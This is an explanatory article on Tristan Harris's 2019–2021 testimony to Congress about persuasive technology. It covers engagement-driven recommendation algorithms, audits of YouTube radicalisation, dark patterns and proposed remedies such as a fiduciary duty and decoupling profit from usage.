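# Tristan Harris's testimony to Congress on persuasive technology, 2019 to 2021

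## Who Tristan Harris was and why Congress called him

Tristan Harris is an American technology ethicist who worked at Google and later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for products that serve their users better. Between June 2019 and April 2021, he testified to three congressional subcommittees about persuasive technology, which is designed to change what people believe or do. He argued that platforms that sell advertising earn more when people stay longer, so they compete to exploit human weaknesses, and that deleting bad posts does nothing to stop that competition.

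### The three hearings

Harris testified at two hearings in the Senate and one in the House. At the first, whose official record is the Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* (2024), Google was the only large platform with a witness. At the second, covered in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Americans at Risk* (2021), the platform witness came from Facebook. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube all had executives on the panel at the third, according to the witness list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Algorithms and Amplification* (2021). Monika Bickert of Facebook and the Harvard researcher Joan Donovan each appeared with him twice.

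| Date | Subcommittee and chair | Other witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June 2019 | Senate Commerce: Communications, Technology, Innovation and the Internet (John Thune) | Maggie Stanphill, Google; Stephen Wolfram, Wolfram Research; Rashida Richardson, AI Now Institute |
| 8 January 2020 | House Energy and Commerce: Consumer Protection and Commerce (Jan Schakowsky) | Monika Bickert, Facebook; Joan Donovan, Harvard Kennedy School; Gus Hurwitz, International Center for Law and Economics |
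| 27 April 2021 | Senate Judiciary: Privacy, Technology, and the Law (Chris Coons) | Monika Bickert, Facebook; Lauren Culbertson, Twitter; Alexandra Veitch, YouTube; Joan Donovan, Harvard Kennedy School |

A witness at such a hearing speaks for about five minutes and files a prepared statement, which is usually longer and has more figures. Members then take turns asking questions. They can send more questions in writing afterwards, and the committee publishes the witness's written answers in the hearing record. Publication can take years. The record of the June 2019 hearing, for example, has a Government Publishing Office date of 2024. Some questions also go unanswered, as when Donovan had sent no replies by the time the House committee published its record of the January 2020 hearing.

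Harris was less precise in some of these texts than in others, so it helps to know which one a claim comes from. In a short prepared text for the 2019 hearing, he wrote that he had studied at Stanford with "the founders of Instagram". In the longer paper that follows it, he wrote that he had been project partners with one founder. In *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, a talk to Stanford students, Harris (2017) named that partner as Mike Krieger.

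None of this is a finding by Congress. Subcommittees invite witnesses to argue for positions, and printing a statement doesn't commit any member to it. Harris ran an advocacy group and came to ask for government action, and the companies' witnesses had their own interests.

### From Stanford to Google

Harris learned from doing magic tricks as a child that a magician can steer which card you pick while you feel entirely free, an idea he later put to senators. He calls the similar advantage a platform has over a user whose behaviour it can predict and influence an "asymmetry of power".

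Harris finished a computer science degree at Stanford in 2006 and began a master's there. In a 2016 profile for *The Atlantic*, available as getAbstract's *The Binge Breaker*, Bianca Bosker describes him joining the Persuasive Technology Lab of B. J. Fogg, an experimental psychologist whose course was popular with future founders. Harris was involved with the lab as a student, and his website uses the word "coursework". Among other things, the class studied how clicker training for dogs might apply to products. For example, an instant "like" after someone posts a photo can reward posting and help turn an occasional habit into a daily one.

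Harris told Bosker it troubled him that only one of the ten sessions dealt with ethics. Fogg replied that the subject ran through the whole course. The lab's own account, preserved in LittleSis' *Stanford Persuasive Technology Lab*, at least partly supports Fogg. By that account, the lab began teaching the ethics of persuasion soon after it opened in 1997, and in 2006 it made a video to warn the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about problems including the political use of "persuasion profiles". Harris remembers a similar thought experiment from the last class, in which you know everything about how one person's mind works and can use that knowledge to persuade them of anything. He said that ten years later, that question had become his job.

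Harris left the master's programme to start Apture, whose software let readers highlight something on a news page and learn more about it. The company raised $4 million and had a team of 12. Harris recruited people by talking about learning, but he sold the product to publishers such as *The Economist* by promising that readers would spend more time on their sites. It took him some time to admit that the two pitches differed. Google bought Apture in 2011, but Harris told the Stanford students that he had "soft landed" the company and felt he had failed.

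At Google, Harris worked on Gmail. His team spent months refining how the app looked and felt, but he says nobody asked whether email was making people's lives better. So he wrote up his objections in a 144-page slide deck, *A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention*, and sent it to ten colleagues. It reached more than 5,000 employees, including Larry Page, then the chief executive. An executive offered Harris a position studying ethical design. Bosker gives his title as "product philosopher", while Harris says he chose "design ethicist" himself.

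It led to little change at Google. Harris told Bosker that he ran into "inertia", since product schedules came first and fixing broken tools came before rethinking whole services. Chris Messina, a designer at Google at the time, remembered that people nodded a lot and then went back to work. Harris left in December 2015 to promote Time Well Spent, a campaign for software that respects people's time. He funded it himself and was its only employee in 2016. In 2018 he founded the Center for Humane Technology with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando, according to the center's *About Us* page.

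Harris told senators he had come to them because he had tried to change Google from the inside and failed. He wrote that companies lack the incentive to change, and that only outside pressure from policymakers, shareholders, the media and advertisers had worked.

An Associated Press report from July 2019, carried by Sentinel Colorado, credited Time Well Spent with eventually pushing Apple and Google to build screen-time tools into their phones. Google's *Technology for today's world* instead presents YouTube's viewing totals and break reminders as a continuation of what the company had always tried to do. Whichever account is right, these tools leave it to the user to stop. Harris had already dismissed that approach in 2017, saying that when a chess program keeps beating you, it makes little sense to work on your relationship with chess.

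Harris appealed to the technology industry before legislators. In the 2017 talk he looked first to device makers such as Apple and Samsung, which could limit what apps do to people without undermining their own business model, and then to governments. He was still appealing to the industry in April 2019, when he presented his ideas in a San Francisco jazz hall to about 300 people, a few of them from Apple, Google and Twitter, according to Axios' *Former Googler outlines how Big Tech can stop "downgrading humanity"* (2019). "Human downgrading" is the Center's name for linked harms, from shorter attention spans to loneliness and political polarisation, that it attributes to the competition for attention.

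### What "persuasive technology" means

Fogg coined the term as a graduate student in the 1990s. Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, defined a persuasive computer as an interactive technology that attempts to change attitudes or behaviours. An attempt requires intent, so a rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas does not persuade them. Machines have no intentions either, so Fogg looked for the intent in the people who design, give or use them. The intent could be that of a designer who builds a video game to teach children good health habits, a mother who gives her son an electronic organiser to help him become more organised, or a dieter who buys a calorie counter to change her own eating.

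Fogg's examples were mostly of this wholesome kind, and his later book, *Persuasive Technology*, left out coercion and deception. A banner ad that falsely warns of a fault on your computer may change what you do, but Fogg classed that as deception rather than persuasion. By 2010 the field had a commercial side. Fogg was advising corporations, and MIT Technology Review (2010) noted that many of his former students worked at Facebook and Google or had founded start-ups.

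Harris uses the term more loosely than his teacher did. He applies it to feeds and follower counts that influence people without their noticing, and he blames it for results that no designer intended. A feed built to keep people watching fits Fogg's definition, since its makers want longer viewing. If a viewer comes away believing that the Earth is flat, that is a side effect, and Harris's testimony needs separate evidence to show that such side effects are common.

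### How attention becomes revenue

Facebook and YouTube are free for most users and sell space to advertisers. The longer someone spends in the app, the more ads the company can show them. The companies also record each person's clicks, likes and pauses, which helps them guess which ads will work on that person. Companies in this business therefore closely track engagement, which is how much people use a service, measured in watch time, clicks or daily visits.

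Harris argues that competition for limited attention pushes companies towards stronger ways of holding it. If one app starts showing people how many followers they have, they come back every day to check, and its rivals have a reason to copy the feature or find something stronger. He calls this the "race to the bottom of the brain stem", because companies have to exploit ever more basic impulses to keep their share. His usual examples are the pull-to-refresh gesture, which he likens to a slot machine, and the endless feed, which has no natural stopping point.

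Much of the race now runs through recommendation algorithms, software that chooses and ranks what each user is shown. Take a simplified one whose makers have trained it to raise watch time. When a video ends, four things happen:

1. The software pulls a set of candidate videos from the catalogue.
2. For each candidate it predicts how long this viewer would watch, using the viewer's own history and the behaviour of similar people.
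3. It ranks the candidates by that prediction and plays the top one.
4. It logs what the viewer actually did, and the log becomes training data for the next round of predictions.

For example, suppose there is a 60% chance that a viewer will watch a two-minute news clip and a 25% chance that they will watch a twenty-minute conspiracy video. If everyone who starts a video finishes it, the expected watch time is the chance multiplied by the length, which is 1.2 minutes for the news clip and 5 minutes for the conspiracy video. The software therefore plays the conspiracy video, even though nobody designed it to favour conspiracies. The calculation doesn't include whether a video is true or whether the viewer will be glad to have watched it.

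Harris told senators that Google keeps a "voodoo doll" of each user, a model on which it tests one video after another to see which would hold that user longest. His own product work, though, had been on Gmail, where by his account increasing time spent was never an explicit goal.

The companies dispute that they are after users' time. A Facebook spokesperson told Bosker that the company aimed for the quality of the experience, surveyed users every day and had changed its News Feed to penalize clickbait. A ranking system that uses such signals can produce different results from the one described above, and the size of the difference depends on how much weight the company gives them. Nir Eyal, a consultant who wrote a book on building habit-forming products, objected more broadly in the same profile that social media feeds an appetite for entertainment just as television and novels do, that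 older people always complain about the new thing, and that everyone eventually adapts. Harris replied in the 2017 talk that television never involved calculating what would hold each viewer or telling people that they owed a hundred others a response.

### Three legal terms

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, largely shields online services from liability for what their users post. If someone libels you on Facebook, you can generally sue the author but not Facebook. Kaufman (2021) noted in *Senate Judiciary Committee Grills Tech Execs on Algorithms* that by the April 2021 hearing, Congress was considering whether to change the provision.

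A dark pattern is an interface designed to steer users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as one that lets them subscribe with one click but requires a phone call to cancel. The term is hard to define in law. At the January 2020 hearing, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the subcommittee's senior Republican, worried that a strict definition would also cover services people enjoy.

Harris wanted lawmakers to apply a fiduciary duty to platforms. This is a legal duty to act in another person's interest, like the one a lawyer owes a client. It suits relationships in which one side knows so much more than the other that an ordinary contract would be poor protection.

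### Washington in mid-2019

Congress had been interested in the subject for some time. On 1 November 2017, the day Harris gave his Stanford talk, Facebook, Google and Twitter were answering questions in Congress about Russian influence on the 2016 election. In the talk he mentioned Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had built profiles of voters for Donald Trump's campaign. A few months later, newspapers reported that the firm had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent, and its name became shorthand for the use of personal data to influence people.

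That affair was mostly about who held people's data. By the spring and early summer of 2019, the press was asking what the platforms' own software did with it, especially at YouTube. Opening the June hearing, Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, cited a Bloomberg report from April that YouTube had pursued engagement for years while ignoring internal calls to deal with toxic videos. He also cited a *New York Times* report from earlier in June that YouTube's system had been playing a video of children in a backyard pool to people who had watched sexually themed content. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, brought up the Christchurch massacre. The gunman had streamed it live on Facebook, and users had then uploaded the video more than a million times across platforms.

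Senator John Thune's office raised the question of whether platforms should have to disclose or explain their algorithms in its announcement, *Thune to Lead Hearing on Tech Companies’ Use of Algorithms* (2019). At the hearing, Thune said he was also working on a bill to make platforms offer a version of their service that did not use personal data to shape what users saw, so that anyone who disliked personalised ranking could avoid it. The bill would have left that decision to users, while Harris had come to argue that the responsibility belonged to the platforms.

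## June 2019: the Senate hearing on persuasive technology

Harris spoke first. Thune and Schatz had just listed several recent scandals, and he told them the harm was happening "not by accident but by design", because the platforms' business depends on keeping people engaged. He then described the race to the bottom of the brain stem in stages, each more aggressive than the last.

### From the card trick to a legal duty

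A magician who knows the weak points of the human mind doesn't have to be cleverer than the audience. Even someone with a doctorate in astrophysics will pick the intended card. Harris generalized this to machines, writing that people had watched for the point at which machines would surpass human strengths and take their jobs, but had missed an earlier point at which machines could exploit human weaknesses.

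The race began with simple tricks such as pull-to-refresh and the endless feed. Harris compared the feed to a glass that someone keeps refilling from below, so you never see the bottom and don't know when you've had enough.

Harris said companies then found it easier to get users hooked on attention from other people than to win their attention directly. Once an app displays likes and follower counts, users supply the content and give one another reasons to come back. Harris blamed this stage for a rise in depression among teenage girls.

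In the last stage, companies use the "voodoo doll" to compete over who can best predict each user. Harris said Facebook could tell an advertiser when a customer was about to leave a brand, so the maker of Pampers could learn that a mother might switch. He also cited a paper in which software inferred personality traits with 80% accuracy from mouse movements and clicks alone.

Guessing your personality from your mouse movements doesn't by itself change what you do, though. It gives a company power over you only if the company can act on the guess, and Harris had better examples of that. He said that when someone tries to delete a Facebook account, the site shows the faces of friends who will supposedly miss them, choosing the friends most likely to make them stay. An app that wants your data can also wait to ask for permission until you're rushing to find an address. He gave no figures for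 how often such methods work.

Harris called the resulting harms "human downgrading" and treated them as one system because he thinks they reinforce one another. He argued that shorter attention spans favour shorter messages, that people misread short messages about complicated subjects, and that the misreadings make them angrier and less trusting. He compared this to climate change, but said that only about 1,000 people would need to change what they were doing. Each link is plausible, but he showed senators no study that had followed the whole chain.

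Harris based his legal remedy on the asymmetry between platforms and their users. Platforms present their terms of service as a contract between equals, but he argued that they hold more compromising information than any lawyer, doctor or priest. He asked senators to imagine a priest who makes his living selling access to the confession booth and has a computer that predicts what people will confess next. Since the law already imposes a fiduciary duty on professionals with that kind of knowledge, he wanted it to cover platforms too. In a written answer to Thune, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's record, he said such a duty would make the platforms' advertising model illegal.

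That is a far bigger change than the phrase "duty of care" suggests. Harris left most of it unspecified, and said twice in his written answers that he was not a legal expert. A lawyer can ask a client what they want, but a platform with two billion users would need a rule for determining what serves each of them, and a court would need a way to check whether a feed had followed it.

### Google's denial

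Maggie Stanphill, who ran Google's digital wellbeing programme, was there to describe its tools for managing screen time. Thune asked her whether Google used persuasive technology, which he defined as technology designed to change people's attitudes and behaviours. She said it did not. Schatz asked whether she was leaving out YouTube, and she said her answer covered the whole family of companies. She added that Google builds its products for privacy, security and control, and Schatz replied, "I don't know what any of that meant."

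Blumenthal found the denial hard to believe. He said that Google's technology might not convert anyone to the far left or far right, but that the company had at the very least designed it to promote usage. Richardson suggested that the two sides were using different definitions, and that companies have a business reason to prefer a narrow one.

By Thune's definition, Google's own evidence contradicts its denial. *Testimony of Maggie Stanphill* (2019) describes a feature called Wind Down, which turns a phone's screen grey at bedtime to make scrolling less tempting, and reports that the feature cut night-time use by 27% among people who used it. This is the beneficial kind of persuasive technology that Fogg had in mind. Google may have meant only that it doesn't manipulate people against their wishes, which is a narrower claim and harder to check.

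Thune followed up with more than thirty written questions. In four of them he asked whether Google tries to change its users' attitudes, change their behaviour, influence them or manipulate them. Google gave a single answer to all four, describing how its search engine ranks pages without saying yes or no. It rejected Harris's image of a supercomputer pointed at each user's brain, and said it optimised for "user experience" rather than engagement. Thune also asked what share of YouTube users had switched off autoplay. Google didn't provide the figure, which would have helped show how much the controls matter in practice.

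Several Republicans complained instead about political bias. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin read out a list of accounts that Instagram had suggested to his conservative staff, nearly all of them liberal politicians or mainstream news outlets. Harris told him he didn't know how Instagram produced the list. Ted Cruz of Texas questioned Stanphill about leaked documents that he said showed political bias at Google. Jon Tester, a Democrat from Montana, thought the platforms pushed people towards the conservative side.

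### The road to "crazytown"

Harris's most specific charge was against YouTube. He asked senators to picture all its videos on a line, from calm, factual ones at one end to "crazytown" at the other, with its UFOs and conspiracy theories. He said a company that wants people to watch longer will send them towards crazytown wherever they start. Because YouTube has two billion users, he argued, this tilts the "ant colony of humanity" in that direction.

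His examples came from journalists and volunteer researchers:

- YouTube had recommended anorexia videos to teenage girls who watched videos about dieting.
- It had recommended flat-Earth videos to people watching the Moon landing, hundreds of millions of times in all.
- It had recommended videos by Alex Jones, the conspiracy theorist behind *InfoWars*, 15 billion times.
- The most frequent keywords in the videos it recommended included "destroys", "hates" and "obliterates".

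Some of these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Harris compared the 15 billion recommendations with the combined traffic of four large news organisations, but traffic counts actual visits, and people ignore most of the recommendations they see. His keyword list also included "debates" and "debunks", which could appear in the title of a serious video.

When Tom Udall of New Mexico asked about the effect on children, Stanphill said that Harris's information was inaccurate and did not reflect YouTube's current policies or algorithm. Harris answered that he knew the researchers and that they worked unpaid until three in the morning to collect the data. He said YouTube fixed problems one at a time and only under public pressure.

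Stanphill had better support for calling the evidence old than for calling it wrong. Harris had dated the anorexia example to a year earlier and said YouTube had since stopped promoting the flat-Earth videos, but Stanphill named no example that was false. She also testified that changes over the past year had more than halved the US views that borderline content and harmful misinformation got from recommendations, so recommendations had previously sent a good deal of traffic to this material. Google later wrote that it made up less than 1% of viewing. People watch over a billion hours of YouTube a day, and 1% of that would be over ten million hours.

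Harris also said that recommendations drive 70% of YouTube's traffic, a figure he took from Neal Mohan, then the company's chief product officer. Google's written answer was compatible but vaguer, saying that a majority of video views come from recommendations, including those on the home page and in the panel of videos to watch next. The two statements may not refer to the same quantity, since elsewhere in his submission Harris applied the 70% to hours watched. Neither supports his claim that these views come about "not by human choice but by the machines". Someone who picks one of twenty suggested videos has made a choice, although YouTube selected the options. To measure the software's influence, you would need to know what the same person would have watched without it.

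Harris misreported a source in his spoken testimony. *From Memes to Infowars*, Evans's article for the investigative group Bellingcat, examined how 75 fascist activists had been "red-pilled", their term for conversion to far-right beliefs. According to the summary in *Red pill stories* (Karas, 2025), the evidence came from leaked chat messages. Of the 75 activists, 39 credited the internet with their conversion, and YouTube was the website they discussed most. Harris's written testimony reported this correctly, but he told Udall that 50% had named YouTube itself as the cause.

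### What later audits found

Researchers have since tested Harris's "crazytown" account in several ways, and their results depend partly on which version of YouTube they studied. YouTube began recommending borderline videos less often in January 2019, so an audit from that summer describes a different system from the one that produced most of his examples.

In a 2020 paper, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues analysed about 330,000 videos from 349 channels and more than 72 million comments. They found that many people who commented on white nationalist videos had earlier commented only on milder ones. They also collected over two million recommendations between May and July 2019. Recommendations from milder channels led easily to a middle group that came close to white nationalism without openly endorsing it. Openly white nationalist videos could be reached only through channel recommendations,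 not video recommendations. These findings gave Harris some support, but the comments don't show why people moved to more extreme videos, and the recommendations were not personalised.

Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues had better data on what people watched. In a 2021 paper, they tracked the web browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019, which covers the period Harris was describing. They found a small and fairly stable audience for far-right videos, and little evidence that recommendations were driving people to them. Many viewers arrived from other websites or from searches.

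Research on the later algorithm has mostly produced similar results. Annie Chen and colleagues recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020 and found that most views of extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. These viewers often subscribed to the channels, and people who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for them.

Muhammad Haroon and colleagues reported a more mixed result in 2023, after running 100,000 automated accounts with different political leanings. The recommendations didn't become meaningfully more extreme as the accounts kept watching, but a growing share came from channels the researchers classed as problematic, especially for accounts on the far right. That share never exceeded 2.5%, though over a third of the accounts received at least one such recommendation.

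Hosseinmardi's group built bots that copied real people's viewing histories and then followed only YouTube's recommendations. The group reported in 2024 that the bots went on to watch less partisan videos than the people they had copied, and that the difference was largest for the heaviest partisans. If YouTube were pushing everyone towards extreme videos, the bots should have watched more partisan videos than the people did.

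In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues published four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a video site they had built to resemble YouTube. They slanted the recommendations and found limited effects on people's political opinions. The experiments were short, so they provide little evidence about the effects on someone who watches every night for years.

Activists themselves still attribute much of their conversion to YouTube. Karas studied how members of Patriotic Alternative, a British fascist group, described coming to their politics. City St George's, the London university where he works, reported in January 2026 that 33 of 40 activists called social media an important part of their conversion, and 27 named YouTube. Many said its algorithm had nudged them towards more radical videos. The accounts date from 2019 to 2023, though some of the conversions could be older. They come only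 from people who joined, so they don't show how many others saw the same recommendations and lost interest.

The audits make it unlikely that YouTube pushes its users in general towards extremes. They don't rule out a smaller effect on people already inclined that way, which could still matter a great deal on a service of this size. Outsiders can no longer run experiments on the algorithm of 2016 to 2018, so the strongest version of Harris's claim about that period is hard to settle.

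### Choice, liability or a new business model

The other two witnesses accepted that there was a problem but wanted different remedies. Stephen Wolfram, a computer scientist who runs a software company, argued that nobody could usefully explain a modern ranking system, because it learns distinctions from examples and most of those distinctions match no human concept. He therefore expected little from rules that require explanations, and proposed letting users choose who does the ranking.

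Under his plan, YouTube would still store the videos, sell the ads and work out the features of each video and user. It would pass those features to an outside company chosen by the user, such as a newspaper they trust, which would decide the final order of the videos. To protect privacy, the outside company's software would run on YouTube's machines, and YouTube would pay the company a commission. In a second version, the platform would keep the ranking but follow constraints written by an outside company, such as showing equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning items.

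Google replied that people could already choose among search engines and news apps, but none of those would let anyone else rank the videos on YouTube. A better objection is that Wolfram's proposal leaves the advertising in place. A ranking company paid from ad revenue might also earn more when people stay longer, and would then face the pressure Harris complained about.

Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, preferred public oversight. She wanted companies to assess an algorithm's likely effects and publish the results before releasing it, as with environmental impact assessments. She also wanted the executives who set a system's goals to be legally liable, not front-line staff who had no say in its design. Harris endorsed four of her seven recommendations, including the impact assessments, but he wanted to change what companies earn money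 from. A feed can remain just as profitable after an assessment shows that it harms people.

At the end of the hearing, Thune asked whether users should be able to switch to an unfiltered version of a service. All three were lukewarm. Wolfram expected companies to make the unfiltered version bad on purpose. Richardson said users would first need to understand what they were giving up. Harris doubted that many would choose it, because a personalised feed saves time. He said Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, had reported that people found the algorithmic feed more relevant than a chronological one. Harris was more worried about society losing a shared version of the truth, which an individual setting would not help restore. Wolfram asked who would decide what that truth was.

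### Paying platforms less for longer use

Blumenthal asked in writing what else Congress should do, and Harris answered with his most concrete economic proposal, which was to decouple a platform's profit from how often and how long people use it. His model was the energy industry, where companies once earned more when customers used more power. Regulators in some places broke that link so that a utility would not lose money by helping people save energy.

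Harris described a system in which heavy energy users pay higher rates and the extra money goes to renewable energy. In the usual form of decoupling, by contrast, the regulator sets the revenue a utility may collect and adjusts prices when sales are higher or lower than expected. Harris's version for platforms is closer to a tax on heavy use. A company could profit from a basic amount of use, and its earnings beyond that would pay for diverse media and research into better technology.

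In an invented example, a platform earns 10 cents in advertising for each hour someone spends on it, so a two-hour visit brings in 20 cents. A regulator sets a threshold of 30 minutes a day. The company keeps the 5 cents from the first half hour and the other 15 cents go to a public fund, so the company would earn nothing more by keeping that person for a third hour.

The company would still want everyone to reach 30 minutes, and it could pack more ads into that time. If it earned 20 cents from the first half hour, it would earn as much as before. A single threshold would also treat a two-hour lecture like two hours of scrolling. Harris presented the idea as a series of "what if" questions and didn't suggest a threshold or a rate. He also asked what would happen if companies stopped tying staff bonuses to engagement, which would be easier to try.

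This proposal is hard to reconcile with the fiduciary duty he also proposed. If that duty made the advertising model illegal, there would be no advertising profit left to cap. Harris didn't say whether he saw decoupling as a first step toward the duty or an alternative to it.

### The two bills

Neither of the two bills most closely tied to the hearing went as far as Harris wanted. Thune introduced one of them, the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, in October 2019. It would have required large platforms to tell users when personal data shaped what they saw, and to offer a version that used only data the user had knowingly provided for that purpose, such as search terms. He reintroduced it in 2021. In July 2024, the Senate voted 91 to 3 to pass a larger package on children's online safety that included a version of the bill. The House never voted on the package, and it lapsed when that Congress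 ended in January 2025.

The DETOUR Act, introduced in April 2019 by Senators Deb Fischer of Nebraska and Mark Warner of Virginia, would have barred the largest platforms from using dark patterns, or deceptive designs, to obtain consent or personal data. It would also have barred them from running psychological experiments on users without their informed consent. The senators reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023, but no version reached a vote in the full Senate. When Fischer asked Harris what the government should do besides passing her bill, he returned to the business model. He said Netflix probably had far fewer dark patterns because its users pay for it.

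## January 2020: the House hearing on manipulation and deception

The House subcommittee held a hearing in January 2020 to discuss deepfakes, dark patterns and bots. Deepfakes are videos altered or generated with artificial intelligence, often to show a person saying something they never said. Bots are automated accounts that pass as people. Facebook had announced a deepfake policy the day before, and Monika Bickert, who ran its content policies, was there to explain it.

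Under the policy, Facebook would remove a video if someone had used AI to make a person appear to say something they hadn't said and the average viewer would be fooled. Schakowsky quickly found that this didn't cover a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, that someone had edited to make her seem drunk. The video had drawn millions of views. Bickert confirmed that Facebook would not remove it under the policy, though the company had labelled it false. Joan Donovan called such crude edits "cheapfakes" and thought they were a bigger threat than AI-made fakes.

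Harris departed from his prepared remarks and said people kept blaming a few bad apples, such as deepfakes, bots or dark patterns, when the platforms themselves had become "dark infrastructure".

### Dark infrastructure

Harris meant that 2.7 billion people depend on Facebook to make sense of the world, much as they depend on a power grid for electricity. If private companies built nuclear plants that started melting down, nobody would accept being told to buy a hazmat suit. He thought platforms did the same thing when they left users to protect themselves.

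He cited research to show that this infrastructure favours division and falsehood. In one study, Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought political ads on Facebook in 2019 and found that reaching people who disagreed with an ad cost more. Facebook's auction favours ads that Facebook predicts the viewer will like. Harris said this gave polarisation a "home field advantage", which is fair as a description of the ads.

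The other study supports him less well. In his prepared statement, *Unregulated Tech Mediation → Inevitable Online Deception → Societal Harm* (2020), Harris wrote that fake news spread six times faster than true news on Twitter. Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues found in 2018 that false stories reached 1,500 people about six times as quickly. But they also found that bots spread true and false stories at about the same rate, so they attributed the difference to people's decisions to share. Twitter made sharing easy, but the study doesn't show that its software ranked false stories higher than true ones.

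### A "digital update" for existing agencies

Harris's prepared statement lists six policy directions. The first, a new idea, is for Congress to give existing agencies a "digital update", extending each one's powers to the online version of whatever it already oversees. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, could monitor fake clicks and fake users. Harris thought a new agency for the whole internet would come "way too late". The list also repeats his earlier proposals to create a fiduciary duty and to decouple profit from attention.

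Frank Pallone, who chaired the full committee, asked Harris whether the government should collect more information. Harris said that platforms, unlike tobacco companies, can tell which of their customers are addicted, because they know how often each person checks the platform and who is using it late at night. He said the Department of Health and Human Services could therefore ask Facebook every quarter how many users in an age group were addicted, and what it would do next quarter to reduce that number. Facebook would have to do most of the work, so a small agency could keep up with a very large company.

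Suppose Facebook reports that 200,000 of its users aged 13 to 15 open the app more than 100 times a day. It then stops sending them notifications at night, and by the next quarter the number falls to 150,000. The drop isn't necessarily progress, because the teenagers may be making fewer, longer visits and spending more time on the app overall.

Harris mentioned 100 checks a day as something companies could count. But he had also told the hearing that people check their phones 150 times a day, so a threshold of 100 might include many ordinary users. Psychiatrists have no agreed alternative, since the main American diagnostic manual doesn't list social media addiction as a disorder.

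The agencies also have less power than Harris implied. The National Institutes of Health, which he named, mainly funds and conducts research, and the health department has no general authority over social media companies. Congress would have to pass a law before either could force Facebook to answer. Schakowsky ended the hearing by saying that a future regulatory framework might include audits like the ones Harris described. The European Union has since passed the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess each year the risks they pose to minors and to users' mental health, and to pay for independent audits.

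### Rules that stayed on television

Schakowsky asked Harris whether anything illegal offline should also be illegal online. He answered that society had been losing protections as activities moved to the internet. Television rules once protected children from certain kinds of advertising during Saturday morning cartoons and required stations to charge politicians equal prices for election ads. Those rules didn't apply to YouTube and Facebook when they took over those audiences.

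He was broadly right about the gap. American law limits advertising during children's television to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays. In the weeks before an election, a station can't charge a candidate more than its lowest commercial rate for the same kind of slot. Ali and colleagues found that two candidates can pay different amounts to reach the same voter on Facebook, because an auction sets the price of each ad.

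Harris exaggerated when he described an "unlawful virtual internet society", because a federal law already restricted the collection of data from children under 13. In September 2019, Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle claims that YouTube had broken that law, and YouTube stopped showing personalised ads on children's videos the same week as the hearing.

Extending broadcast rules to the internet would also raise a constitutional problem. Broadcasters use public airwaves under licence, which is one reason the Supreme Court has let the government regulate them more heavily than newspapers. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Court refused to treat the internet the same way. Harris didn't explain how his proposal would comply with that ruling.

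### Facebook's defence

Bickert wanted the committee to judge Facebook by how well it enforced its rules. The company worked with more than 50 fact-checking organisations, put warnings over posts they had rated false, and showed those posts to fewer people. It had removed more than 50 networks of deceptive accounts in the previous year, compared with one in 2016. But when Darren Soto of Florida asked whether Russians could still use Facebook to organise a fake rally, as they had in his state in 2016, she said only that enforcement was "not perfect".

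Harris replied that there were far too few fact-checkers for the amount of material. He also mocked Facebook's removal of 2.2 billion fake accounts in one quarter, saying he was sure it had got all of them. Bickert presented such removals as a success, and Nextgov's *Experts Recommend Expanding Agencies’ Authorities to Combat Online Deception* quotes her total of more than 5 billion for the first three quarters of 2019. The number of accounts removed doesn't show how many are left.

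Jerry McNerney of California asked Bickert to commit to an independent audit of Facebook's work on disinformation by June. She offered to answer questions but did not agree to the audit. Harris compared the company to an Exxon that also owned the satellites that measure pollution. Donovan, a researcher, had the same complaint, and said Facebook's attempt to share data on the 2016 election with scholars had collapsed over privacy concerns. She added that when a platform deletes posts, the best evidence of a manipulation campaign can disappear. Members of Congress later wrote bills to give researchers access to platform data.

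Harris also argued that Facebook was spending too little on security. He said Los Angeles spent 25% of its budget on security and Facebook only 6%, about a quarter of the city's share. Both percentages are defensible, depending on which totals you use. The city's police department had an operating budget of about $1.7 billion in 2019–20, which was 16% of the city's $10.7 billion budget, or more than 20% with pensions and other costs included. Facebook expected to spend more than $3.7 billion on safety and security in 2019, about 5% of its revenue.

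The comparison is still not very useful. Facebook was spending about twice the police department's operating budget, but that came to about $1.40 per user, while Los Angeles was spending more than $400 per resident. Facebook looks generous or negligent depending on the measure, and neither figure measures how much security a social network needs.

Republicans were more worried about who would decide what was true. Cathy McMorris Rodgers said the answer to misinformation was "more speech, not less", and that people should make decisions for themselves. Larry Bucshon of Indiana didn't want companies or the government to judge what was true. Greg Walden of Oregon sympathised with Facebook, because members of Congress yelled at it both for removing posts and for leaving them up. These objections apply more to the deepfake policy than to Harris's audits, because an agency could ask how often children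 use an app at night without judging any posts.

### Are dark patterns just persuasion?

Gus Hurwitz, a law professor, made the strongest case for moving slowly. He agreed that dark patterns deserved the committee's attention, but said they were much older than the internet. Shops arrange their floors to influence what people buy, and companies pass customers from one representative to another when they try to cancel. He thought the evidence of harm was uncertain and worried that a ban on bad design would also prohibit good design.

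Buddy Carter of Georgia, a former retailer, offered the supermarket chain Piggly Wiggly as an example. He had always heard that it got its name because customers had to wiggle through the whole store before they could leave. Harris said that people visit a supermarket only occasionally, while some children spend ten hours a day online. He also said that a shop manager knows only a little more about marketing than the customer, which is far from the asymmetry of power he had described to the Senate.

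Hurwitz replied that the same power could help people. Harris had repeated his 2019 examples of YouTube leading viewers towards conspiracy theories, so Hurwitz asked what would happen if autoplay led them towards education instead. A ban on autoplay would prevent both, which is a good argument against banning a feature outright. But it doesn't answer Harris's point about incentives, because a company that earns more from longer viewing will use autoplay for education only if that keeps people watching.

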